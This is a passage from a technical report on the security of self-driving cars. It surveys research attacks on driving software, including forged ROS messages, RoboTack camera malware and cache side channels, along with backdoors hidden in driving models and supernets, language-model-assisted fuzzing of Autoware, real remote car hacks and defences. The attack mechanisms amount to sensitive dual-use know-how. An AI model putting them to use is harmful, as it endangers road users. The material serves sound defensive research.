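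| Luo and colleagues | An ordinary program on the same processor | Infers the route | A simulated robot and recorded drives |
| Liu and colleagues | The ability to alter a model | Makes the car veer at a chosen trigger | A driving simulator |

None of the four teams attacked a real car as it drove. Their results show the damage that can follow a break-in, but they are weak evidence of how likely a break-in is.

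### How a false message gets accepted

Modules in ROS exchange messages through named channels called topics. For example, the lidar driver publishes point clouds on one topic, and the perception module subscribes to it. In the original version, ROS 1, a central program called the master keeps a directory of topics. To publish, a program registers its name and the topic with the master. The master sends the program's address to the subscribers, which then connect to the program directly.

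This exchange requires no password, certificate or signature, so a program that identifies itself as a lidar driver can publish just as the real one can.

A topic can have several publishers, so a rogue program can add its messages to the genuine ones. The subscriber receives both, and if a false object list alternates with a true one, obstacles may appear and disappear. To keep the false picture steady, the attacker also has to stop the genuine publisher or take it over.

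ROS 2 replaces the master with the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard in which programs find one another by announcing themselves on the network. Any participant with access to the DDS network can publish messages, call services and change parameters unless the operator has set up optional security plugins (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026, *LLMSec-AV*).

With the plugins, each program holds a certificate from an authority that the car's developer controls, along with a signed list of the topics it may use. Programs check each other's certificates before they exchange data. The plugins can also encrypt messages and attach a code that a program without the right key can't compute. Developers also have to choose the strict setting, because the permissive one lets a program without a certificate run unprotected.

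This extension protects against unauthorized participants on the network, but a compromised module already has a valid certificate and can keep publishing on its own topics.

### What a compromised module can do

Hong and colleagues assumed that such an extension, built for ROS 1, was in place and working, then looked for ways one compromised module could still cause a crash. The weakness they found is that permissions apply to whole messages, although a message can have dozens of fields and a module may need only a few of them.

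Modules in Apollo 5.0 never used 520 of the 749 message fields they received (69.4%). Of the 203 fields they published, 61 (30.1%) were copies of data from another module, and the publishing module could alter these copies. Apollo's developers said they wanted a liberal message format to encourage outside contributions. The problem comes more from the design of the messages than from the middleware. Shen and colleagues list Apollo as based on ROS only up to version 3.0, and Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Autoware.

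Their first attack starts from a component of the satellite positioning driver that copies the car's position and orientation into a message. The perception module uses this message to convert an obstacle's position from the sensor's coordinates to the map's:

y = A·x + b

Here x is the obstacle's position as the sensor measures it, A is a rotation, b is a shift, and y is the resulting position on the map. The compromised component adds an offset to b, so the car ahead appears further away and in another lane. In the simulator, offsets of at most 15 on two axes over about five seconds led to a collision. The component also receives the car's speed, which it doesn't need, so the attacker can wait until the car is travelling fast.

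The second attack starts from part of the lidar driver. The perception module uses the width and height in a point cloud message to work out how many points to copy. If the attacker sets either number to zero, the module copies no points and the lidar software detects no obstacles. A third attack steals the vehicle identification number, which Apollo included in a message that the positioning driver received. Thieves can use such numbers to disguise stolen cars. Baidu's developers confirmed that all three attacks are valid if the attacker controls the relevant module.

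An empty point cloud removes every obstacle from the lidar data at once, in any weather, while a patch on a sign affects only one object at a time. A compromised module can also send the planner physically impossible scenes, such as a truck that jumps sideways.

But impossible data is the easiest kind to detect. A working lidar on a street always returns some points, so a one-line check that rejects empty point clouds would stop the second attack. A careful attacker therefore has a reason to send errors that look ordinary.

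### Malware that waits for the right moment

Jha and colleagues designed their malware, RoboTack, to cause small errors when they would do the most harm. It slightly changes the pixels from one camera, which shifts the detector's box around a vehicle or pedestrian a little to one side. The tracking software then calculates a false path for that object.

RoboTack exploits the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method. For each new frame, the filter predicts where the object should be, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the detector's box. It is designed for detector errors that are random and average out to zero. If the errors have a typical size σ and are independent, their average over n frames shrinks to about σ/√n. An attacker who shifts every box by the same amount in the same direction adds an error that doesn't shrink. RoboTack can therefore keep each shift within one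 standard deviation of normal noise and still move the track.

This should leave a statistical trace. Over 14 frames, a constant shift of one standard deviation would produce an average about 3.7 times the size that independent noise typically produces (√14 ≈ 3.7). But a real detector's errors are not independent. Detectors often miss or misplace the same object for many frames in a row, so a monitor that flagged every such streak would also raise alarms when there was no attack.

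To choose its moment, RoboTack uses a measure called the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

The distance d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it will travel before stopping under the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The difference, d_safe minus d_stop, is δ. A car at 12 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop, so if a stationary van is 40 metres ahead, δ is 16 metres. If the malware makes the van seem to leave the lane for one second, the car covers another 12 metres and δ falls to 4. After another half second, δ is below zero and only braking harder than is comfortable can prevent a crash. A small neural network in the malware learns how δ will change with distance, speed, acceleration and the length of the attack, and the malware starts the attack when a short one will be enough.

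RoboTack was tested in about 2,000 simulated drives with Apollo. It forced emergency braking in 75.2% of 851 runs and caused what were counted as accidents in 52.6% of 568 runs. Attacks on random objects at random times forced emergency braking in 2.3% of 131 runs and caused no accidents. Random timing is a weak baseline, so the comparison mainly shows that timing matters a great deal. The simulator stopped whenever the car came within four metres of an object, and the safety threshold was set at that distance, so some of the counted accidents may be near misses that last-moment braking would have prevented.

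The attack succeeded in 84.1% of runs that targeted pedestrians and 31.7% of runs that targeted vehicles. It needed 14 consecutive frames for pedestrians and 48 for vehicles. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's weaker detection of pedestrians.

The malware doesn't alter the steering or brake commands, because the team assumed that the carmaker had protected the CAN bus. A CAN monitor would therefore miss the attack, since the commands are valid and come from the legitimate driving computer, which is working from false video.

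### Location leaks through a shared processor

Luo and colleagues studied an attacker who only wants to know where the car is going. The operating system stops the attacker's program from reading the sensors or the car's position, but the program shares the processor's cache with the localization software.

The attack program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out. The attacker learns roughly how much memory the other program used, but nothing about the content of its data.

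For one common localization method, adaptive Monte Carlo localization, memory use reveals how the car is moving. The method keeps a large number of guesses about the car's position, called particles, and compares each guess with the lidar data. It uses more particles when it is less certain:

N = (k − 1)/(2ε) · {1 − 2/(9(k − 1)) + z·√(2/(9(k − 1)))}³

N is the number of particles, k is the number of map cells that the guesses are spread over, ε is the error that the engineers will tolerate, and z depends on how sure they want to be of staying within that error. With ε = 0.05 and z = 2.33, guesses spread over 30 cells require about 500 particles, and guesses spread over 300 cells require about 3,600. Turning increases uncertainty, which increases the number of particles. In practice the software mostly switched between its minimum and maximum number of particles, which gave the attacker a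 simple record of straight stretches and turns.

Luo and colleagues trained a model to match such records to known routes and tested it on lidar recordings from a car driven around Oxford, England. The model picked the correct route out of seven in 74.6% of cases when the attack program ran on the same processor core as the localization software, and in 73.0% when the program could run on another core. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

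The seven routes were segments of a single ten-kilometre drive, and the attacker had already collected data on all of them. Identifying one trip among thousands of possible trips through a city would be much harder. The method also can't tell a left turn from a right one, so it may confuse mirror-image routes in a grid of streets, and it reveals almost nothing on a long motorway. The attack fails against localization software whose memory use doesn't depend on how the car moves, such as a plain Kalman filter.

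The weakness extends beyond this method because much perception software also does more work when the scene is complicated, and manufacturers save money by running several functions on one chip. Luo and colleagues cite Visteon's SmartCore, a commercial product that runs entertainment and driver assistance on the same processor.

### Backdoors in driving models

A backdoor is built into the driving model itself, so unlike the attacks above, it doesn't need a malicious program running on the car while it drives. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can add one without the original training data. They computed a trigger pattern that strongly activated a few internal units of a finished model, then briefly retrained the model on artificial inputs so that those units controlled the output. In their simulator, the altered model drove normally until a roadside billboard showed the trigger.

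Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a change, because the engineers don't know which pattern to show the model. Finding a backdoor is even harder if the model's structure changes while the car is driving. A supernet is one large set of weights that contains very many smaller networks, called subnetworks. A car could run a small subnetwork when it needs a quick answer, such as at high speed, and a larger one when it has more time.

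*VillainNet*, which Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues presented at the ACM security conference CCS in 2025, hides a backdoor in only some subnetworks of a supernet. During training, the attacker rewards the false output in the target subnetworks and penalises it in the others, by amounts that depend on how similar each is to the target. If the car runs the target subnetworks only at certain speeds or in certain weather, the backdoor could respond to its trigger only under those conditions. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on two supernets.

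Defenders had to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted versions. If they choose subnetworks at random, an average of 66 means that about 1.5% of subnetworks contain the backdoor. The chance of missing it in n tests is then (1 − 1/66)ⁿ, which is still more than a third after 66 tests and falls below 5% only after almost 200.

The experiments used image classifiers trained on small pictures, including German traffic signs, not a complete driving system. The result matters for cars only if their makers adopt supernets and an attacker can interfere with training. But it shows that a design that saves computing time can greatly increase the computation needed to inspect a model.

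### Searching driving software for flaws with language models

All of these attacks start with a flaw or an insider. In August and September 2026, a group centred on the University of Alabama published two studies that used language models to look for flaws in Autoware, which runs on ROS 2.

Driving software can look correct and still have a flaw. In an example from the September study by Haque and colleagues, a controller calculates a steering angle from the car's position, then replaces any angle above a safe maximum with the maximum and any angle below a safe minimum with the minimum. But a position field in a ROS 2 message may legally contain "not a number" (NaN), a special value that computers use for undefined results, and the calculated angle is then NaN too. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so the NaN angle passes both checks and reaches the steering.

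*LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, August 2026) began with an automatic analysis of 185 software packages, which found 2,274 places where the code checks its inputs. Of these checks, 1,789 compare a value with a range or threshold, while only 22 check whether data is out of date and 6 check whether a number is valid. The classification is approximate, but it suggests where attackers and reviewers might look first.

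The group then selected 740 places in the code where outside data could influence a safety-relevant decision. For each place, two language models each wrote one test program with background information on the code and one without, 2,960 in total. The programs were meant for fuzzing, in which a tool runs software on huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes.

Only 701 of the programs compiled on the first attempt. Most of the others failed because they didn't include the right parts of Autoware. The group returned the error messages to the models for up to three rounds of repair. One model eventually got all its programs to compile, but often by replacing the missing parts of Autoware with simple substitutes of its own. In total, 652 programs reached the fuzzing stage and 37 crashed, always in the substitute code.

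The September study tested whether models could at least locate the faulty code. Haque and colleagues collected 46 locations that Autoware's developers had later repaired, and gave two models 161 functions from the older code to examine. One model, given a list of 18 typical weaknesses, reported a problem within ten lines of 76% of these locations. A model that reports many problems will be near some real ones by chance, and the same number of reports placed at random within the code this model flagged would have matched about 38%. Of four conventional code analysers, three found none of the 46 locations, and the fourth found one while raising 1,301 alerts.

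Without the list of weaknesses, the same model still found 70% of the locations, so the list contributed less than readers might infer from the headline figure. The list mostly helped the model label its findings.

| | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code examined | 740 places | 161 functions |
| Test programs attempted | 2,960 | 187 |
| Programs that reached fuzzing | 652, mostly running substitute code | 13 |
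| Crashes | 37, all in substitute code | 0 |
| Confirmed weaknesses | 0 | 0 |

Neither study confirmed any new weaknesses, but this doesn't show that Autoware is secure. In September, 173 of the 187 test programs did not compile, so most of the suspected flaws were never tested. The 76% figure also calls for caution. The group added 41 of the 161 functions because they contained known problems, and it inferred the weak locations from the repairs, with only medium confidence in most cases.

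Both studies used the same two open models, which are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results are a poor guide to what stronger models can do. The step that failed was connecting a test program to a large body of software, which an experienced engineer can do by hand. A list of likely weak points would already save such an engineer time, whether defending or attacking.

### Defences and their cost

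**Message authentication and least privilege** together help protect against compromised modules. Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs, and Hong and colleagues apply this to individual message fields. Their system analyses the driving software in advance to find out which fields each module uses. While the car drives, the system erases the fields that a receiver doesn't need, so the positioning driver never gets the identification number. If a module should only copy a field, the original source adds a digital signature to it. If the module changes the field, the signature no longer matches and the system requests the original data again.

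An attacker could instead replay an old message whose signature is still valid, so the system also rejects messages that arrive too late. With its limits set to catch 99% of replays, it wrongly rejected no more than 5.5% of genuine messages of any type. It made no errors in tests based on the two obstacle attacks. In the first, for example, a replayed message helped the attacker only if it was at least four seconds old.

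The driving software normally took 110 milliseconds to turn a position estimate into a control command. With the protection on, it took 118 milliseconds on average and 138 in the worst case, which matters more than the average when a deadline is hard. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds and 39 centimetres in the extra 28.

Signing a single field took about 1.8 milliseconds and accounted for most of the delay, while checking a signature took 0.1 milliseconds. The team used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short by current standards, and longer RSA keys would be slower. Newer elliptic-curve signatures are stronger and much faster, so a modern version should add less delay.

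This defence leaves a large gap because it can't restrict a module that needs to change its data. A perception module has to write the object list, so if an attacker controls the module, the system will treat every false entry as legitimate. *AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022) criticises existing defences as too narrow and too tied to one platform, and proposes a central framework that enforces policies for the driving system. A central monitor could also check the content of the data, for example by rejecting objects that jump sideways, but an attack like RoboTack might evade such rules because it is designed to look like normal noise.

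Jha and colleagues explain that makers leave **camera data** unencrypted because of its volume and the delay that encryption would add. An authentication code for each frame would be enough, because the car needs to know that nobody has altered the pixels but doesn't need to keep the video secret from its own components. However, an uncompressed eight-megapixel camera with 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 360 megabytes a second, so the camera and the computer would both need dedicated hardware to keep up.

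**Isolation** keeps programs from affecting one another. Luo and colleagues recommend separate computers for driving and for everything else, unless processors can guarantee that programs don't influence each other's timing. A second computer costs money but doesn't slow the driving software. Dividing a shared processor's cache between programs is cheaper but leaves the driving software with less cache.

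Modules inside the driving software are harder to isolate from each other. Copying a large point cloud from one program to another takes time, so developers often run several modules as one program and let them share memory. An attacker who takes over one of these modules may be able to read or change the others' data without sending a message that the middleware could check.

**Secure boot** checks software before it runs. A small program in permanent memory verifies the signature of the next program, which verifies the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. The car won't run anything that someone has altered in storage. The checks delay start-up but not driving. If the computer can check one gigabyte a second, ten gigabytes of software and models take ten seconds. Secure boot doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine software after the car has started. It also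 can't detect a backdoor added to a model during training, because the company will have signed that model.

**Checks on models and training data** happen before the software reaches the car, so they add no delay while it is driving. Developers can record where each piece of training data came from and sign finished models, which makes later tampering, like that of Liu and colleagues, easy to detect. They can also search a model for hidden triggers. For each possible output, Neural Cleanse (2019) calculates the smallest pattern that would make the model give that output for almost any image. If one output needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a backdoor.

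That method suits a sign classifier with a few dozen possible answers. An end-to-end driving model outputs a path, and there are too many possible paths to compare them all. A supernet multiplies the work further, since testing one subnetwork may reveal nothing about the next. An inspector could search only the subnetworks the car will use and remove the others, but this would sacrifice some of the flexibility that made the design attractive.

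## Attacks through the car's links to the outside

Most studies of compromised driving software assume the attacker is already inside the car's systems. An attacker could get in through a modern car's mobile data connection, its Bluetooth or its account on the maker's servers. In 2015 two researchers reached the brakes and steering of an ordinary Jeep over a mobile phone network.

### The Jeep Cherokee

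In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe the five years of debate that preceded their attack. In 2010, researchers at two US universities connected to a car's CAN bus and showed that false messages could stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that anyone with physical access could just cut a cable. The next year, the same groups got in remotely through the radio's music software, the Bluetooth software and the car's mobile connection. Valasek and Miller then showed on a Ford and a Toyota that CAN messages could also turn the steering wheel, which was possible because automatic parking and lane keeping need steering that a computer can control.

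They chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee after comparing the designs of many models. It had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and several driver-assistance features, and they could afford one. Its head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, one for comfort functions such as climate control and heated seats and the other for the brakes, steering and transmission.

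The attack had four stages:

1. **The mobile network.** The head unit accepted connections from other devices on the Sprint network without authentication, according to IOActive (2018), Valasek's employer at the time of the research. The attacker needed access to that network but could be far from the car.
2. **The head unit.** Control of this computer gave access to the radio, the climate control, the display and the car's location.
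3. **The chip between the head unit and the CAN buses.** The head unit's main processor could not send CAN messages itself. A second chip handled that traffic, and the researchers replaced its firmware (built-in software) with a modified version.
4. **The control units.** The modified chip sent messages that the units for the engine, brakes and steering accepted as genuine.

The journalist Andy Greenberg was driving the Jeep on a highway when the researchers cut its transmission. He wrote in *Wired* at the time that they could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the wheel only in reverse. The flaw in the head unit affected many Chrysler models, but the researchers had tested their full set of physical attacks only on the Jeep, according to the trade magazine ITS International.

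Owners had to install Fiat Chrysler's patch from a USB stick or visit a dealer. The company also recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, Sprint blocked the vulnerable port on its network. This also protected cars without the patch.

Designers can learn the most from the third stage. If the second chip had accepted only firmware with a valid signature, the attacker would have controlled the radio but not the brakes. Some cars also separate the entertainment network from the networks for the engine and chassis. *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lexus that does this with a central gateway.

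### Carmakers' servers

An owner's phone app usually sends its commands to the carmaker's server, which passes them to the car. An attacker who controls the server, or an account on it with the right permissions, can send commands to the car without exploiting any flaw in the car itself.

Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a flaw that he and Shubham Shah found in Subaru's connected-car service in November 2024 and made public two months later. Someone who knew only a customer's number plate could start, stop, lock or unlock the car and download a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. The flaw affected customers in the United States, Canada and Japan.

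In 2025, Zveare's *Unexpected Connections* described a similar weakness in a system that more than 1,000 US car dealers used. One function let a user impersonate any other user, which made two-factor login useless. Zveare could then locate and unlock cars of one brand, which Jalopnik's *White Hat Hacker Exploits Flaw To Unlock Cars And Data* does not name.

Shah and Curry published their largest case in November 2026. Two carmakers used the same brand of identity software for customer logins, and in both systems an administration console still accepted its default password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, the researchers got past a firewall, ran their own programs on the login servers and could have opened a session for any customer. They tested this by unlocking and starting a car with its owner present. Changing the account's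 password did not log the owner out of the app, and the researchers could divert the app's notifications, so a victim might not have noticed the attack.

A second route, in one carmaker's Australian system, could start from a number plate. According to iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles*, the carmaker had left administrator credentials for a test system in the Android app that every customer downloaded, and they also worked on the live system. The system required a second login factor, but the researchers bypassed it. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* adds that they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to guess hidden server addresses, one of which let them overwrite any customer's password. Guessing addresses is a much simpler task than the tests on Autoware, where language models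 had to connect a test program to a large body of driving software.

The sessions gave the researchers the same access as an owner, including the car's location, the locks and remote engine start and stop, according to their account quoted in Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*. They did not report control of steering or brakes. The engine stop command is probably less dangerous than it sounds, because in owners' apps it normally just cancels a remote start.

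Nobody has reported criminal use of these flaws, but Shah and Curry did not say whether they had looked for it.

### Bluetooth and the Volkswagen ID.4

In November 2026 the Hungarian security company PCA Cyber Security showed journalists from *The Times* an attack on an electric Volkswagen ID.4. The attack began with four flaws, together called PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software that several carmakers buy from OpenSynergy.

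The researchers used a computer outside the car to operate its heating, wipers and sunroof and to track its position. They also read text messages and contacts on a connected phone, and recorded a conversation through the car's emergency-call microphone. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* reports that an administrator account without a password helped them gain further access once they were in.

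Volkswagen says that the steering, brakes and accelerator were out of reach. Rinnovabili's *Attacco hacker Volkswagen* notes that the researchers did not demonstrate control of them, but this does not prove that nobody could reach them. According to Autotypos' Greek report *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026), the team also got past the barrier that isolates the entertainment system from other parts of the car. The Jeep attackers had to get past a similar barrier, the chip between the head unit and the CAN buses.

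In 2025 Volkswagen said that the attack works only if the attacker is within five to seven metres, the ignition is on, the car is in pairing mode and someone in the car approves the connection, according to SC Media's *Widespread automobile hacking likely with PerfektBlue Bluetooth bugs*. PCA warns that some systems may be vulnerable before pairing, depending on how the carmaker set them up. Reports also mention a second route through Apple CarPlay, and Autotypos writes that the demonstration needed physical access to the car's interior, though accounts differ on this.

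They also disagree about how long the repair took. Cybernews gives 18 months, but the dates that the companies have published point to a longer period:

- **May 2024:** PCA reports the flaws to OpenSynergy, according to OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue*, the supplier's own statement.
- **19 June 2024:** PCA confirms the flaws in the ID.4 and tells Volkswagen.
- **September 2024:** OpenSynergy sends patches to its customers, though PCA says that some carmakers did not have them until June 2025.
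- **7 July 2025:** PCA publishes its findings.
- **November 2026:** Volkswagen starts sending update 3.9.1 to older cars.

Volkswagen therefore took more than 28 months from PCA's first warning, and about 16 months from publication. The 18-month figure may start from a later, separate report about the ID.4.

Cars with version 3 software receive the update over the air, while Clubic's *Écoute de l’habitacle et suivi GPS* (2026) reports that those with version 4 have to visit a workshop. Volkswagen told the German site heise that the older versions took longer because it had to change its planned update schedule and repeat its safety approvals. ecomento's *VW bringt Batterie-Vorkonditionierung per Update in ältere ID.-Modelle* (2026) describes the same update mainly as a way to preheat the battery before fast charging. The update needs the owner's consent and a battery that is at least half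 full, and the first wave covers a limited number of cars.

Add-on devices can open a car to the same kind of attack. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that thieves could unlock at least 2.2 million cars over Bluetooth through anti-theft units that dealers had installed. The seller released a patch in July 2026.

| Case | Attacker's position | Steering or brakes | Time from report to repair |
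|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee | Anywhere on Sprint's network | Yes, with limits on speed | About nine months |
| Subaru | Anywhere online | Not reported | Within 24 hours |
| Two carmakers' login servers | Anywhere online | Not reported | About two hours |
| Volkswagen ID.4 | Within Bluetooth range | Not demonstrated | More than 28 months |

A company can fix a server flaw in one place, but it has to fix a flaw in the car's own software on every car. The server cases exposed far more cars at once, but they did less harm than the Jeep attack could have, because the servers could send only the few commands that the carmakers had built for their customers.

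### What a driverless fleet adds

The servers of a driverless fleet send its cars much more than door commands, and an attacker who controlled them would gain more.

| Link | What a false message could change | Where researchers tested something similar |
|---|---|---|
| HD map updates | Lane lines, speed limits, positions of signs and lights | A real traffic service, and a test vehicle that builds its own map |
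| Remote operator | A suggested path or permission to proceed, and in some designs the steering | A testbed for remote surgery |
| Software updates | Anything the software controls | Real cars |
| Cloud computing | The object list, the driving commands and their timing | A model car |
| Messages from other vehicles | Objects outside the car's own view | Simulation and some real-world experiments |

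An attacker who falsifies **HD map updates** could move a lane line by a metre or delete a STOP sign from the stored map. The car could then no longer rely on the map to know about the sign if a patch hid it from the camera.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert showed how easily false data can enter a shared map. He pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam on an almost empty street. He didn't have to break into any system, because the phones were legitimate participants. This changed the map's traffic data but not its lane geometry. Lou and colleagues made test models draw the wrong road layout, which is closer to the effect a false HD map might have, but they attacked the camera rather than an update channel.

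**Remote operators** exchange data with the car, so an attacker could send the car a false instruction or show the operator false video that leads them to give the wrong advice. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the link between a surgeon's controls and a surgical robot. They delayed and altered commands, and could also make the robot unusable by repeatedly triggering its emergency stop. This was a laboratory robot, but a car with a similar stop function could have the same weakness.

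The operators can also become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could cross junctions with dark traffic lights but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and that the number of requests had created a backlog. No attacker was involved, but someone who could make many cars ask for help at once might produce the same result without stealing an operator's password.

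**Software updates** are the most valuable target for an attacker, because a false update can replace the driving software. The Jeep attack included a false firmware update, although the researchers installed it from inside the car. In 2016 a team from Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, also replaced firmware to reach the brakes of a Tesla Model S. Tesla sent out an over-the-air fix within about ten days and began to check signatures on such firmware. Both attacks worked on real cars, but neither team tried to take over a carmaker's update server, which could let an attacker reach the whole fleet.

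**Cloud computing** matters if a remote server does part of the car's driving. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested an extreme version of this setup with a Duckiebot, a small model car for teaching and research. The car sent its camera images to a server, which detected objects and lanes and returned speed and steering commands.

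In one test, an attacker with access to the server slightly altered each image before detection. Precision, the share of reported objects that are real, fell from 0.73 to 0.22. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, fell from 0.68 to 0.15. The RoboTack malware similarly alters a camera feed on board a car, but if a server drives many cars, the error would reach all of them.

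In the other test the attacker only slowed the connection or dropped some of its data. The car drove around a small track with three STOP signs:

| Connection | STOP signs obeyed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 |
| 100 ms delay | 3 of 3 |
| 150 ms delay | 0 of 3 |
| 250 ms delay | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5% of data lost | 2 of 3 |
| 2% of data lost | 1 of 3 |
| 5% of data lost | 1 of 3 |

The paper gives only one result for each setting, so the jump from no missed signs at 100 milliseconds of delay to three at 150 may be partly chance. The text also says three signs were obeyed at 0.5% loss, which contradicts the table. Delays this long could still matter on the road, because a full-size car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250.

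Al Islam and El-Wakeel also recorded the network traffic and identified the camera images in it as ordinary picture files. Encryption would hide the images from an eavesdropper but would not prevent a delay. Waymo avoids the delay problem by making driving decisions on board. The Duckiebot results apply mainly to designs that need an answer from the server within a fraction of a second.

**Messages from other vehicles** report things that the receiving car's own sensors can't see, so false ones are hard to check. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who takes part in such an exchange and sends invented sensor data. The attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time in simulation, and the team reproduced them in real-world experiments.

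They also built a defence in which cars compare their views of areas that several of them can see. In simulation it caught 91.5% of attacks and raised false alarms in 3% of normal cases. Attacks would be rare on the road, so most alarms would be false. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, the check would raise about 300 false alarms for each attack, and a car that braked at every alarm would be a hazard.

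### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stalled, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The service had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some waited nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

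If each of 1,000 cars had an independent 1% chance of breaking down that evening, about ten would stop, give or take three. If a hundred stop together, the cause is almost certainly a failure in something they share, such as a server, a network, a piece of software or a map.

It is much less clear which of these failed. The police called it a "system failure" in a preliminary finding and said they were still investigating. According to an account quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, but the customer service agent who answered the emergency call blamed the network. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a stop on the spot. The FintecDaily article also refers to a cloud failure,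 but says that Baidu had not disclosed the cause by 5 September, when the service had partly resumed in the outer districts.

The lost connection is therefore a plausible explanation, but Baidu has not confirmed it. Neither the police nor these reports mention any sign of an attack, so the stoppage is not evidence that someone has hacked a robotaxi fleet. It still matters for security, because an attacker who caused the same fault could stop the cars without steering any of them. If the cars stop when they lose contact with the server, the attacker would only have to interrupt the connection, which is far easier than forging a command the cars would obey.

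The cars' reaction also created a danger. According to the commentary, there were several rear-end collisions with the stationary taxis, and the emergency buttons brought no effective help. But the passenger quoted in FintecDaily reached an agent within seconds, so the experience seems to have varied from car to car.

### Defences for external links

**Signed updates** let a car check who made its software. The company computes a short fingerprint of the update and signs it with a secret key. The car recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The update should also carry a version number that always increases. Otherwise an attacker could send an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

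If the secret signing key is on the update server, anyone who breaks into the server can sign anything. Uptane, an open framework for vehicle updates that researchers at New York University helped to develop, uses one set of keys, which the company can keep offline, to sign the list of genuine software. A separate server decides which car gets which version. The car installs an update only if it is on the signed list and the server has assigned it to that car, so an attacker who takes over the server can choose which genuine version a car gets but can't add a new one.

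Signatures do not help if the company itself signs a bad update. In November 2023 the US carmaker Rivian sent out the wrong version of an update, and the screens in some of its cars stopped working. The company halted the rollout after it had reached a small part of the fleet. Sending an update to a few cars first, as Volkswagen does, also limits the damage. In a fleet of 20,000 cars, a first wave of 1% exposes 200. However, this also delays security fixes for most cars.

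Strong operator authentication has to cover every way into the system. One carmaker's Australian system and the dealer system that Zveare entered both asked for a second login factor, but an attacker could bypass it in each case. A hardware key for each operator is much harder to steal than a password, but it would not have protected the login servers that Shah and Curry entered, because they used the administration console instead of a customer's login.

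So a company should also limit what any one account can do. A remote operator normally handles a few cars at a time, so the server can refuse a request from one account to redirect fifty. It can also require a second person's approval for commands to the whole fleet. The car itself can treat an operator's path as a suggestion and reject it if the sensors show an obstacle. This check does little against an obstacle-free path to the wrong place, as in the JackZebra attack.

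**Map checks** compare the map with what the car's own sensors measure. For each landmark i, such as a pole or a lane marking, the car computes the difference

rᵢ = zᵢ − (R·mᵢ + t)

where mᵢ is the landmark's position on the map, zᵢ is its position as the sensors measure it, and R and t are the rotation and shift that convert map positions into the car's own coordinates. If the sensors are accurate to about 10 centimetres and a false update has moved a lane line by one metre, the difference is ten times the normal error and easy to notice.

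Comparing the map with sensor data exposes tampering only if the car checks the entries that were changed. Localization software often relies on poles, kerbs and buildings. An attacker could leave all of these in place and move only the lane lines in the map, and the car would then find its position correctly but follow the wrong lane. Other map entries, such as speed limits, have no shape to measure. If an update raises the limit on a road where the next sign is a kilometre away, the car can't check the new limit against its sensors until it gets there.

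Roadworks change roads every day, so a car can't treat every difference from its map as an attack. A company can wait until several cars have reported the same change before it updates the shared map. If each car is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, three cars will all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. But a patch at the roadside can fool every car that runs the same model, and then three reports are only slightly stronger evidence than one. Reports from different kinds of sensor, such as camera and lidar, would be better evidence.

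**When the link fails**, a car should stop where it is only if it can no longer drive safely. A car that has lost only its connection to the company still has its sensors, map and driving software. It can finish the trip, or leave the road at the next suitable place, and decline new passengers until the connection returns. The commentary on Wuhan describes a draft Chinese standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

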